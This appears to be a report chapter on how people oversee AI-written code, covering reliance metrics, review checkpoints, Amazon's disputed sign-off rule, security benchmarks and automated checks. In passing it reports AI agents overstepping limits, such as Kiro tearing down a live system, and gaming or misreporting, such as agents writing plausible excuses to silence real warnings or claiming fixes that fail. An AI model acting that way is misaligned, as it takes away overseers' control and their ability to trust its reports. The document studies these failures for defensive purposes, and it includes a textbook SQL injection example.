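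A useful warning for a software team might therefore be that the agent's code often checks whether a user has logged in but not what that user is allowed to see. A ministry might warn its reviewers that a reference with complete page numbers can still be invented. Reviewers can use these warnings to decide where to look, but the warnings need updating when a new model makes different mistakes.

### Can the interface make people think for themselves?

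To compare designs, researchers need to measure how often people rely on AI too much or too little. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines *overreliance* as how often a person gives the same answer as the AI when the AI is wrong, and *underreliance* as how often the person gives a different answer when the AI is right. Suppose an AI gets 15 questions out of 20 right. A user who adopts three of its five wrong answers and rejects three of its 15 right ones has 60% overreliance and 20% underreliance. Both numbers matter because someone who rejects every answer has no overreliance but gets nothing from the AI.

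*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies into two broad groups. Some make people consider the evidence for themselves, and others try to show them how reliable the AI is.

The best-known remedy in the first family is *cognitive forcing*, which keeps people from seeing the AI's answer immediately. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested it with 199 participants making decisions about nutrition. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for the suggestion and others had to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

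That is an obstacle, since people can often switch to a tool that annoys them less, but it doesn't show that the designs were bad. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people choosing cars found searching with a language model more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions. A manager who picks tools by user satisfaction may well pick the one that makes people check least.

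Forcing also adds time to checking, which is already slow. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying suggestions from Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Writing a whole program or policy paper by hand before looking at the AI's version would defeat the purpose of using AI. In a quicker version, Joost could write down, before he opens the diff, who should be able to download an invoice and where the code should enforce that. Ruth could list the claims for which she expects to see evidence before she reads the draft. At three minutes per request, Joost would spend a little over two hours a month on 44 requests, about as many as each developer opened in the company that He and colleagues studied. Whether this quicker version would work as well as the laboratory one is an open question.

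In the second family, a system can mark passages where it has low confidence. Blanchard and colleagues report that highlighting such words can change people's behaviour, though they doubt that many organisations will offer it. People also rely less on wrong answers that begin with something like "I'm not sure, but", although *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that the effect depends on the wording. However, a model can invent a reference with high confidence, and a reader who has learned to look only at highlighted text will miss it, just as the students missed the events that their aid didn't announce.

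Showing sources has better support. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people rely less on wrong answers and somewhat more on right ones, while explanations written by the model made people rely more on both. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this is probably because a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. In *From Text to Trust*, adding an analysis written by a language model to AI predictions about people's income or reoffending made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. So if Marta's agent attaches three fluent paragraphs on why its change is safe, Joost may become more willing to approve it without being better able to judge it. A test that logs in as one customer and asks for another's invoice would help him more.

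With links to sources, Ruth would probably have caught the invented article. Links would help less with a real article that says something different from what the draft claims, because she would have to read it to notice.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* points out that most of this research asked people to choose between a few answers, one of which was right. Joost's decision to approve or refuse a change is at least similar in form. Ruth's work is different because she accepts or alters hundreds of sentences in a draft, often without noticing that she has decided anything. No interface can sensibly make her stop and form her own view before each one, so somebody has to choose the few claims that are worth the interruption, ideally before the draft exists and looks finished.

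## At which points in a coding workflow should a person check?

Reviewers have limited time and tend to pay less attention when faults are rare, so a team has to decide where in the workflow to use reviewers' time. A person can check an AI-written change at seven points, from the task description to monitoring after release.

| Checkpoint | What the person can see | Faults it is best placed to catch | Main cost | How it fails |
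|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The task in words | A missing or mistaken requirement | Thinking time before any work exists | The writer leaves out what seems obvious |
| Plan | The agent's intended approach | A wrong approach or too wide a scope | A few minutes of reading | The plan omits the detail that matters, or the agent departs from it |
| Each action | One command or request for access | Damage that never appears in the code, such as deleted data | Constant interruptions | People approve out of habit |
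| Finished change | The diff, the test results and the explanation | Faults in the logic of the code | The most reading time | There is too much code, and all of it looks plausible |
| Merge | Approvals, check results and the current shared code | A missing owner, or a clash with someone else's change | Waiting for a person with authority | The approver signs without reading, or people go around the gate |
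| Staged release | The software running for testers or a few users | Faults that depend on real data or equipment | A slower release | Nobody tries the harmful case |
| Monitoring | Measurements and complaints from everyday use | Faults that need time or rare conditions to appear | Users meet the fault first | The monitor measures the wrong thing |

A later check can often make up for a missed earlier one. A reviewer who reads the diff may still notice that the task description left something out, although by then the agent has built the wrong thing. Action approval is the main exception, because reading the finished code can't undo the leak of a password.

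### The task and the plan

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and asked what made them step in while an agent was working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The three most common reasons all concern what the agent should be doing, which is easiest to settle before it starts.

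A written specification also affects every later check. In the survey, 63% of developers said they compared the agent's output with the requirements, but that comparison can't reveal a requirement nobody wrote down. Joost had only a description of a button to compare Marta's change with, so nothing prompted him to look for an ownership check.

Writing all this down takes time and can cancel out the benefit of using an agent. Thirty-eight percent of respondents said they worked without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves.

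A plan takes the developer less work because the agent drafts it. Reviewing it is a good time to notice that a small request is about to become a large change, but the agent may not follow the plan. Developers who had stepped in because an agent changed too much were more likely to want it to pause when it departed from the plan (59%, against 34% of the others). More than half of all respondents also wanted a pause when instructions were ambiguous. That helps only if the agent detects the ambiguity, and an agent that has misread a task may carry on.

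### Each action the agent asks to take

While it works, an agent may ask for permission to run a command, install a package or read a file. Last Week in AWS, a blog about Amazon's cloud business, reports that in December 2025 Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, tore down and replaced part of a live system, which took Cost Explorer offline in mainland China. According to Futurism's *Amazon Admits Extensive AI Use Is Wreaking Havoc on Its Core Business*, Amazon blamed such incidents on how it controlled users' access, not on the AI's autonomy. Whatever the cause, reviewing the finished code is too late to stop a command like that.

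Requiring a person's approval doesn't ensure that they check the action closely. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, but 64% of all respondents often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This share was 61% among careful code reviewers and 67% among the others, a difference that is not statistically significant.

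Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review more carefully. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

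These figures are self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible. The shares are also lower for single types of action, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, though 21% is still a lot for files that sensitive.

Limiting what the agent can access is probably safer than asking people to approve each request, because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. If the agent's account can't open the customer database, a developer doesn't have to notice late on a Friday that it is asking to. Wu and colleagues recommend dividing actions into those the agent can take automatically, those that need approval and those it may never take. Developers then get fewer requests, and each one is more likely to need careful review.

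They also advise teams to agree on these permissions together. In their data, who was using an agent explained 28% of the variation in how much freedom it got, while the kind of work explained only 2%. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, so many of the others would struggle to reconstruct a harmful command afterwards.

### The finished change

In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Reviewers therefore need a way to decide, before they start reading, which changes deserve a careful reading.

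Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 people with code-review experience how they assess AI-written pull requests. Most did not reject AI-written code on principle. They wanted a limited scope, a rationale that made sense for the project, evidence beyond passing automated checks, someone to answer questions, and an owner to maintain the code after it is merged.

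Before starting a review, 67% of respondents wanted the automated checks to pass, 57% wanted a clear description and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for putting off a review request was a vague, AI-generated description (65%). About half would put off a very large change that hadn't been split into parts, or one that changed the software's behaviour without adding tests.

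The researchers supplied most of these options, so the percentages may miss other things that matter to reviewers. The survey also can't show that requests meeting the conditions contain fewer faults. But it does show who has to do the extra work when the conditions aren't met. If Marta saves an hour by submitting a change without working out why it is safe, Joost has to spend that hour working it out himself.

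A model can write a polished description of a code change in seconds, so a good description no longer shows that anyone understood the change. Rahman and colleagues suggest that reviewers may therefore give more weight to visible human involvement, such as a contributor answering questions.

Marta's invoice button would have met most of the conditions. It was small and had an obvious purpose, its tests passed, and Marta was there to answer questions and maintain it. But it lacked evidence about its particular danger, such as a test with two customers' accounts. A third of the respondents who proposed team rules wanted the evidence to depend on the kind of change, such as a note on how to undo a change to a database.

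Reviewers already vary their caution with the type of change. If the automated checks had passed, 74% of surveyed reviewers would probably accept an AI-generated clean-up without further explanation, but only 5% would accept AI-generated security-sensitive code. The largest gap between human and AI authorship was for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), where 52% would accept a human's version without more explanation and 20% would accept an AI's. The AI question always came second and used slightly different wording, which may explain part of the gap.

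### The merge, and Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

The merge is the team's last chance to keep a change out of the shared code, so managers who worry about AI often require an extra approval there. Amazon reportedly did this in March 2026, after a series of outages on its shopping site. Junior and mid-level engineers had to get a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relies on the *Financial Times*.

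In a published response, Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Other reports make the denial harder to assess. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says the *Financial Times* saw two versions of an internal document, and that a reference to AI-assisted changes had been deleted from the later one. NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers, during which engineers needed two people to review their work and had to use a formal documentation and approval tool.

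Both sides could be partly right, because the reset NDTV describes depends on which system an engineer changes, not on whether AI helped. But the public evidence doesn't settle whether Amazon ever introduced the disputed senior sign-off rule.

Such a rule probably would not have prevented these outages. NDTV reports that an outage on 5 March, which led to 6.3 million lost orders, followed a change deployed without the formal approval process. Requiring another signature doesn't help if people can skip that process, but software that blocks unapproved releases would. A senior engineer reviewing code also wouldn't normally see the wiki advice that a colleague had followed.

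The rule would also have taken a lot of time. Suppose a senior engineer signs off the work of five juniors, each of whom opens 44 pull requests a month, the average He and colleagues found at the company they studied. At 15 minutes per request, that takes 55 hours, about a third of the senior engineer's working month. Under pressure, many people would spend two minutes on each request instead, and the record would not show the difference.

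Amazon does not seem to have published any figures on whether the reset reduced outages. In June, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reported that the company's top security engineer considered the usual model of human approval broken because people are inconsistent. In October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) presented a revised guideline that puts outcomes ahead of the choice of tools. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that the guideline describes counts of code changes and reviews as "deeply flawed" when disconnected from results. By that standard, a count of sign-offs wouldn't show that the reset had worked.

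### Release and monitoring

In a staged release, a team gives the new version to testers or a small share of users before everyone else. People can then judge what the software does without reading the code, but they will see only the faults that occur during the trial. If a fault affects one visit in 10,000 and the trial covers 1,000 visits, it has about a 10% chance of appearing (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). Marta's fault would be even less likely to appear, since ordinary use doesn't trigger it.

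Monitoring covers the remaining visits, but by then users are exposed to the fault, and monitoring may take a long time to find it. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) recounts Microsoft's initial report on a November 2026 outage of its office software. In July, Microsoft had released a fix containing a bug that made servers lock up under a certain kind of load, and the bug was in use worldwide for more than three months. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, and Woodruff believes people wrote and reviewed the software in the traditional way. Conventional releases therefore have this problem too, and a team that reads less of its code will depend on monitoring even more.

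### When agents both write and review the code

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe a team that could barely read its own code. A woman with no formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice, including scheduling, payroll and note-taking help. One agent wrote the code, and separate agents reviewed it without access to the development conversation. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records.

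She kept control of a few decisions. She approved or revised each plan before the agent started, tried the result in a private test version and decided whether it went live. She also chose which lessons the agents would carry over to later sessions. The agents could not reach the live data, so protecting it didn't depend on her judgement in the moment.

This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as intended, but less well for things she knew about only through other software. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a fault and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

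Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. Suppose a system has 100 checks, of which 80 pass, five fail and 15 never run. The report would show a pass rate of 94% (80 out of 85), although only 80% of the checks had passed. The operator would see a better figure because part of the checking had broken down.

Ferris and Bonilla draw four questions from these incidents. Does the check measure the outcome that matters, or only something that usually accompanies it? Is there evidence that it ran? Do missing results stay visible? Can a wrong result set off something harmful before a person intervenes? Answering the first question for a backup means restoring it and seeing whether the data is there. The operator took a similar approach to her tests. She said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," and recreated a fault to see whether the test would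 fail.

The study covers one person assessing a system she had built, with no comparison group. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the one that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same problems. Ferris and Bonilla found that the project's checks covered 69 of 84 items from established security lists and health-privacy rules, but they don't claim that the platform was secure. The case shows that someone can keep real authority over software without reading its code. It is less clear whether she could answer for a fault like Marta's, because the download button would have worked perfectly in the test version.

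### Ten hours for forty changes

Most teams have people who can read code, but not enough of them to read everything properly. Suppose a team has ten hours of reviewer time for 40 changes. It could spend 15 minutes on each change, or it could use the same ten hours to review five high-risk changes for 75 minutes each and 15 medium-risk changes for 15 minutes each, leaving the 20 low-risk changes to automated checks.

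To compare them, assume that one change in ten contains a serious fault that the automated checks miss. A 15-minute review catches 30% of these faults and a 75-minute review catches 60%. A fault that reaches users costs €100,000 in a high-risk change, €10,000 in a medium-risk one and €1,000 in a low-risk one. These figures are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

| | 15 minutes each | By risk |
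|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented, 5 high-risk changes | €15,000 | €30,000 |
| Harm prevented, 15 medium-risk changes | €4,500 | €4,500 |
| Harm prevented, 20 low-risk changes | €600 | €0 |
| Total harm prevented | €20,100 | €34,500 |
| Faults found, on average | 1.2 | 0.75 |

Reviewing by risk prevents about 70% more harm while finding fewer faults, so a manager who counts faults would choose the wrong plan. The advantage depends on how much the changes differ. If H is the expected harm from a high-risk change and L the expected harm from a low-risk one, reviewing by risk is better when

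5 × H × (0.60 − 0.30) > 20 × L × 0.30

which means that H must be more than four times L. In the example it is 100 times L. A team whose changes all carry similar risks would do better to spread its time evenly.

The plan also fails if the team labels the changes badly. "Add a download button" sounds harmless, so Marta's change could easily end up among the 20 that nobody reads, while a harmless change gets its 75 minutes of review. One such swap reduces the harm prevented to about €28,600, and two reduce it to €22,600. If three of the five high-risk changes are mislabeled, it falls to €16,700, and the team would have prevented more harm by spending 15 minutes on every change.

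Long reviews may also catch fewer faults than the example assumes. If the extra hour raises the share of faults caught from 30% to only 35%, a single swap makes the risk-based plan worse, at about €18,500.

The person who writes a change shouldn't be the only one to label its risk, since a low-risk label gets it through faster. Basing the label on what the code touches, such as customer data, logins or payments, is safer than basing it on the author's description. In its reported reset, Amazon took a similar approach by listing its most important systems.

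The team can also check its risk labels. Cutting each long review from 75 minutes to 60 frees 75 minutes in total, enough to review five randomly chosen low-risk changes for 15 minutes each. Nobody would know in advance which ones. After a few months, the team would have a rough idea of how often it labels dangerous changes low-risk, and could judge whether reviewing by risk was still worth it.

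## What faults does AI-written code have, and can automated checks find them?

Leaving low-risk changes to automated checks makes sense only if the checks find the faults that AI-written code tends to have. They find some kinds reliably and others hardly ever. For example, the few lines of code for Marta's invoice button could contain one fault that a scanner should catch and another that it almost certainly won't.

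### Two faults in six lines

An agent could have written the button's code like this in Python. The example adds a second fault to the one that Joost missed.

```python
1  @app.get("/invoices/<number>/download")
2  @login_required
3  def download_invoice(number):
4      query = f"SELECT file FROM invoices WHERE number = '{number}'"
5      invoice = db.execute(query).fetchone()
6      return send_file(invoice["file"])
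```

Line 1 makes the server run this code when someone visits an address such as /invoices/1001/download. Line 2 blocks visitors who haven't logged in, and line 3 names the function and gives it the number from the address. Line 4 pastes that number into a query in SQL, the language programs use to get information from databases. Line 5 runs the query and takes the first result, and line 6 sends the file to the visitor.

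The added fault is in line 4, which puts whatever the visitor typed straight into the query. If the visitor replaces 1001 with `0' OR '1'='1`, the query selects invoices where the number is 0 or where 1 equals 1. Every invoice meets that condition, so the visitor gets whichever one comes first. This is *SQL injection*, one of many faults that come from a missing input check.

Marta's original fault isn't in any particular line. Nothing compares the invoice's owner with the visitor, which is a case of *broken access control*. Two changed lines repair both faults:

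```python
4      query = "SELECT file FROM invoices WHERE number = ? AND customer_id = ?"
5      invoice = db.execute(query, (number, current_user.customer_id)).fetchone()
```

The question marks keep the visitor's text separate from the query, so the database treats it as plain data. The new condition returns an invoice only if it belongs to the visitor's company. (The code should also show a proper error when no invoice matches.)

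A programmer who knows about SQL injection can see that the old line 4 is wrong without knowing anything about the company. To notice the missing ownership check, they also have to know who may see which invoice, and Marta never wrote that down.

### Invented packages and other faults

Programs rely on packages, ready-made code that other people publish in public registries. A model can name a package that doesn't exist, much as it can invent a journal article. Trying to install it usually fails. But if an attacker has guessed the name and published malicious code under it, the installation succeeds, so checking that a package exists isn't enough. It is safer to let agents install only packages from an approved list.

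Code can also pass its tests without doing what anyone intended. Suppose the only test of a 20% discount checks that a €50 order costs €40. Code that always subtracts €10 passes this test but charges €190 for a €200 order instead of €160.

Some faults are in how a program is packaged for release, not in its logic. *VibeGuard* (2026) describes how Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of its coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026 with a file containing the product's full original source code, about 512,000 lines. Anthropic's development lead had said that Claude Code wrote all of his own contributions to the product. That doesn't show that AI caused the leak, since people also make packaging mistakes. Reading the program line by line wouldn't have revealed the mistake, but an automated check that lists the files in each release and stops if any are unexpected could have.

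### How often is AI-written code insecure?

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one and asked six leading coding agents to write the missing code. They removed code at three sizes, from a single function to a large part of the project, giving 450 tasks. The instructions described what the code had to do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded.

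The agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at only 25.1%. For every agent, at least 48% of the tasks ended in code that worked but was open to the attack. The agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy, the kind of fault Marta's agent made.

Wu, Ge and colleagues chose places where somebody had already made a security mistake, and favoured difficult ones, so their result doesn't mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. Much ordinary code, such as page layout, offers few chances to make such a mistake. Each agent also had only one attempt, with no person to correct it.

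Figures from published code are lower. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 AI-attributed files in public GitHub projects. Python had the highest rate of any language, with at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of files. Because the analysis counts only detectable weaknesses, it would probably miss a fault like Marta's.

The most widely quoted figure comes from Veracode, which sells security testing and reports that 45% of AI-written samples failed its security tests. Software engineer Addy Osmani's *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026) repeats the figure as the share of AI-generated code that contains security flaws, without naming Veracode. That is a much broader claim, because the samples needn't resemble the code that people release. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, reports about 1.7 times as many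 issues in AI-written code as in human code.

Other academic studies report higher rates, but their methods limit what can be concluded from them. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, found exploitable vulnerabilities in every automation script they collected from three chatbots. Claude Code reviewed the scripts for vulnerabilities, so the result depends partly on how well an AI reviewer recognises real faults. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found high-severity or critical vulnerabilities in the vast majority of snippets from seven tools.

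We can't tell from these rates whether people would have done better. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) scanned human and AI-written code with the same tool and found the widest security gap between them in Java. One model's code produced 17,533 warnings about debugging features left switched on, compared with 1,948 for human code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents did no worse than people, but they looked only at merged changes. Those changes had already passed a project's checks, so the two results don't conflict.

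### Agents copy the faults they find

The rate also depends on the code an agent reads before it starts writing. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 pairs of tasks built from real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair asked for the same code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other. On average, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower in the version with insecure code. The insecure code affected every agent in the study to some degree, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

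In a separate experiment, agents wrote new web applications next to existing ones that they didn't need to consult. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by only 3.4 percentage points, compared with having no existing applications. So an agent seems most likely to repeat a fault when the old code does nearly the same job as the new code.

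Agents copied more faults from existing code when told to follow its style. They copied fewer when told to be careful, but still copied some. If Marta's company has an older page for downloading contracts that also lacks an ownership check, her agent may use it as a model for the invoice button. Fixing the contracts page first would therefore make the button safer too.

### What each automated check can establish

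Each check answers a narrow question, and the answer is useful only if people remember how narrow it was.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Result for the six lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler and type checker | The parts fit together, for example that no code treats text as a number | That the program does the right thing | Passes, perhaps with a warning that an invoice may not exist |
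| Static analysis | The code contains a pattern known to be dangerous | That code without warnings is safe | Should flag line 4, but not the missing ownership check |
| Tests | The program gave the expected result for certain inputs | Anything about inputs nobody tried | Pass, unless a test uses two customers |
| Mutation testing | Whether the tests notice small deliberate faults | Whether a requirement is missing | Can show weak tests, but can't remove an ownership check that was never there |
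| Formal proof | A stated property holds for every input the proof covers | That someone stated the right property | Could expose the leak if someone had written down the ownership rule |
| AI reviewer | Nothing with certainty, but it can point out a likely fault | That code without comments is safe | Might notice either fault, or neither |

**Static analysis** searches code without running it. It works well for SQL injection, because a tool can trace the visitor's text from the web address to the query, but it can perform badly on other faults. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a mathematical solver to prove that 1,055 faults in AI-written code were exploitable. Six industry tools together missed 97.8% of them, so a clean scan is weak evidence that code is secure. The miss rate for SQL injection may differ, because a solver can prove only faults that someone can express as a formula.

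Static analysis also produces warnings that a team may reasonably ignore, and developers who see too many of them stop reading them. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* suggests including instructions in the warning that tell the agent to either fix the code or switch the warning off for that line and give a reason. This leaves developers with fewer warnings to read, but someone should check a sample of the reasons, since an agent can write a convincing one for ignoring a real fault.

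Sun and colleagues point out that a successful attack in their security tests proves that the program has a fault, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it has none. The true share of insecure code in their experiments could therefore be higher than they measured.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. When Wu, Ge and colleagues examined existing security tests for their benchmark, they found many that searched the program's text instead of attacking the running program. Sometimes code could pass just by including a certain comment, even though comments don't affect what a program does. The researchers rewrote the tests so that each carried out an attack.

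Many teams judge their tests by coverage, the share of code lines that run during testing, but a line can run without any test checking its result. For example, if a test calls a function that calculates a discounted price and checks only that the result is a number, it covers the whole function but would accept almost any price.

**Mutation testing** measures whether tests detect faults, which coverage does not. A tool makes one small change to the program, such as turning a minus into a plus, and runs the tests again. If they still pass, they can't detect that fault. The tool repeats this with hundreds of changes and reports the share that the tests caught. Floyd's *Your Tests Pass. So What?* gives a worked example in which every test passed, but the suite caught only one in ten planted bugs. One of the missed bugs turned a discount into a surcharge.

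*Mutation testing for the agentic era* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that mutation testing exposed a serious flaw in Arkis, a financial protocol, that would have let attackers drain funds. Coverage figures had not revealed the flaw. Trail of Bits, a security firm, was announcing its own mutation tools at the time, but it is still true that tests can run code without checking its results.

The method's main drawback is the computing time it takes. If a test suite takes two minutes and the tool tries 500 changes one after another, the run takes nearly 17 hours. Teams can shorten this by running the tool only on the files edited in each update.

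**Formal proof** replaces individual test cases with a statement about all of them. Suppose a program stores ten items in positions 0 to 9 and accepts a position *i* if *i* is between 0 and 10. A solver looks for a value that the program accepts but that lies outside the store:

0 ≤ i ≤ 10 and (i < 0 or i > 9)

The value *i* = 10 meets both conditions, so the solver has found a fault and the input that triggers it. If the programmer changes the first condition to 0 ≤ i ≤ 9, no value meets both, which proves that this particular error can't occur.

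The proof applies to the real program only as far as the formula describes it accurately. *Broken by Default* reports that six of seven selected faults caused memory corruption crashes when researchers tried to reproduce them in running code. A proof also doesn't cover rules left out of the formula. Someone could prove that the invoice code never reads past the end of a list, even though it sends every invoice to the wrong customer.

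### Can AI review what AI wrote?

An AI reviewer isn't limited to a fixed list of patterns, so it could in principle consider who owns an invoice. Some evidence suggests that models recognise faults they have just written. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. In *Broken by Default*, models found 70 of 89 proven faults in their own code (78.7%).

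These results support a separate review step, even when the same model writes and reviews the code. But both figures come from code known to be faulty. A reviewer that called all code insecure would find every fault in such an experiment, yet it would be useless in practice. A team therefore also needs to know how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

An agent that finds a fault may still fail to fix it. *SecProbe* (2026) gave agents 353 tasks with vulnerable projects to repair, and no combination of model and tools fully succeeded in more than 30% of them. An agent's claim to have found and fixed a problem therefore still needs an independent test.

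Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues (2026) studied 3,109 agent-written pull requests in public projects in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*. They compared requests reviewed only by AI tools with requests reviewed only by people, all of which had comments but no formal decision.

| | AI reviewers only | Human reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
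| Pull requests | 281 | 1,176 |
| Merged | 45.2% | 68.4% |
| Closed without merging | 34.9% | 21.6% |
| Still open | 19.9% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and colleagues also examined the 98 pull requests that had only AI reviews and were closed without merging. In 60% of these, at most 30% of the comments concerned a significant problem such as a crash, a security flaw or a poor design. They conclude that noisy comments contribute to abandonment and that AI should support human reviewers rather than replace them.

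The data don't establish that cause. A maintainer who cares about a request is more likely both to comment on it and to merge it, so requests without human comments may simply have drawn less interest. Chowdhury and colleagues also didn't measure the comments on AI-reviewed requests that were merged, which may have been just as noisy. They identified useful comments partly by keywords, so they could have counted helpful remarks in unusual words as noise. Above all, a merge rate doesn't show whether a reviewer was right, because rejecting a faulty change is a good result.

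For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Developers said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests.

This comparison could hide a benefit, since the most overloaded developers may be the most eager to try AI review. The survey covers one company, and only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers. Still, the survey gives managers little reason to expect that an AI reviewer will solve their capacity problem by itself. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review declined as AI review spread.

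In the same survey, among those who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half (56%) spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. This division of work is sensible if the AI does catch the simpler faults. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors go through an AI review before submitting a change, so that their colleagues don't have to sort through the AI's comments.

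### How many faults get through several checks?

Suppose a batch of changes contains 100 faults. Tests find 60% of them, an AI reviewer finds 50% of those that remain, and a human finds 40% of what is left after that. The number that escapes is

100 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 12

These rates are illustrative. The important one is the AI reviewer's 50%, because it applies only to faults that the tests have already missed. If the same agent wrote the code and the tests from the same vague description, an AI reviewer working from that description may overlook the same things. Suppose it finds only 20% of the faults that the tests missed. Then

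100 × 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 19.2

so about 19 faults escape instead of 12. To get back to 12, the human would have to find 62.5% of the remaining faults instead of 40%.

An AI reviewer's overall detection rate doesn't show how many faults it finds that the tests miss. If the tests catch 60 of 100 faults, a reviewer that finds 42 of those 60 and only 8 of the other 40 still finds 50 out of 100, the same total as a reviewer that finds more of the faults the tests miss. A team should therefore try out an AI reviewer on faults that got past its own tests. Old bug reports are a good source of these, provided the model can't look up the fixes.

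The calculation also assumes that the human works equally well with or without the AI reviewer. With only tests and a human, 24 faults escape (100 × 0.40 × 0.60). If the weaker AI reviewer joins and the human relaxes enough to find 25% instead of 40%, the result is

100 × 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 24

and the team has paid for an extra check that changes nothing. That is a realistic worry given how people behaved with automated aids in the experiments on automation bias.

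Teams can reduce the overlap by giving each check different information. A tester who has read only the requirements isn't led by the code's assumptions. An AI reviewer with a written list of access rules can check the code against them. Using a different company's model may help too, but if both models get only Marta's description of a button, neither has any information about who owns the invoices.

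### Does anyone still need to read the code?

In July 2026, two prominent programmers took opposite positions on whether to read AI-written code. Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, posted "I read the code". Twenty days later Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to write readable code, said that he read none of the code his agents wrote, because doing so would lose the speed that made the agents worth using. Instead, he relied on what he called "extreme constraints", including several kinds of tests, mutation testing and limits on complexity.

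Martin still reviewed the acceptance tests himself, according to Huxiu's *开发者是否应阅读AI生成代码？* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. These tests describe in near-ordinary language what the software must do, and he read all of them or a sample, depending on how critical the task was. He also tried the finished program by hand. But he didn't read the code of the tools that enforced his constraints. Agents wrote those too, and he trusted them because they had passed their own tests.

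Frédéric Bouchery, a developer who works in a similar way, explains in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code* (2026) that his confidence rests on a detailed specification and on tests that the agent derives from it before writing any code. The agent then turns the tests into an ordinary script, which checks the program without using a language model. Bouchery concedes that the results are only as reliable as the tests.

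Martin changed his position again within weeks. On 19 August he wrote that he barely looked at the code and that controlling the agents was hard, focused work (Goldsmith, 2026, *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*). By mid-September he had largely given up his system of constraints too, writing in a post that the agents had improved so much that he no longer needed it, and that perhaps nobody needed more than a very loose one (quoted in Fowler, 2026, *Fragments*).

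This revision weakens his original argument, but it doesn't support the other side, because he did not say he was returning to reading code. In July he could point to the tests each program had passed. Without those tests, his confidence depends mostly on his experience that recent agents write good code. The benchmark results above suggest that such experience is a poor guide to security, because insecure code usually works.

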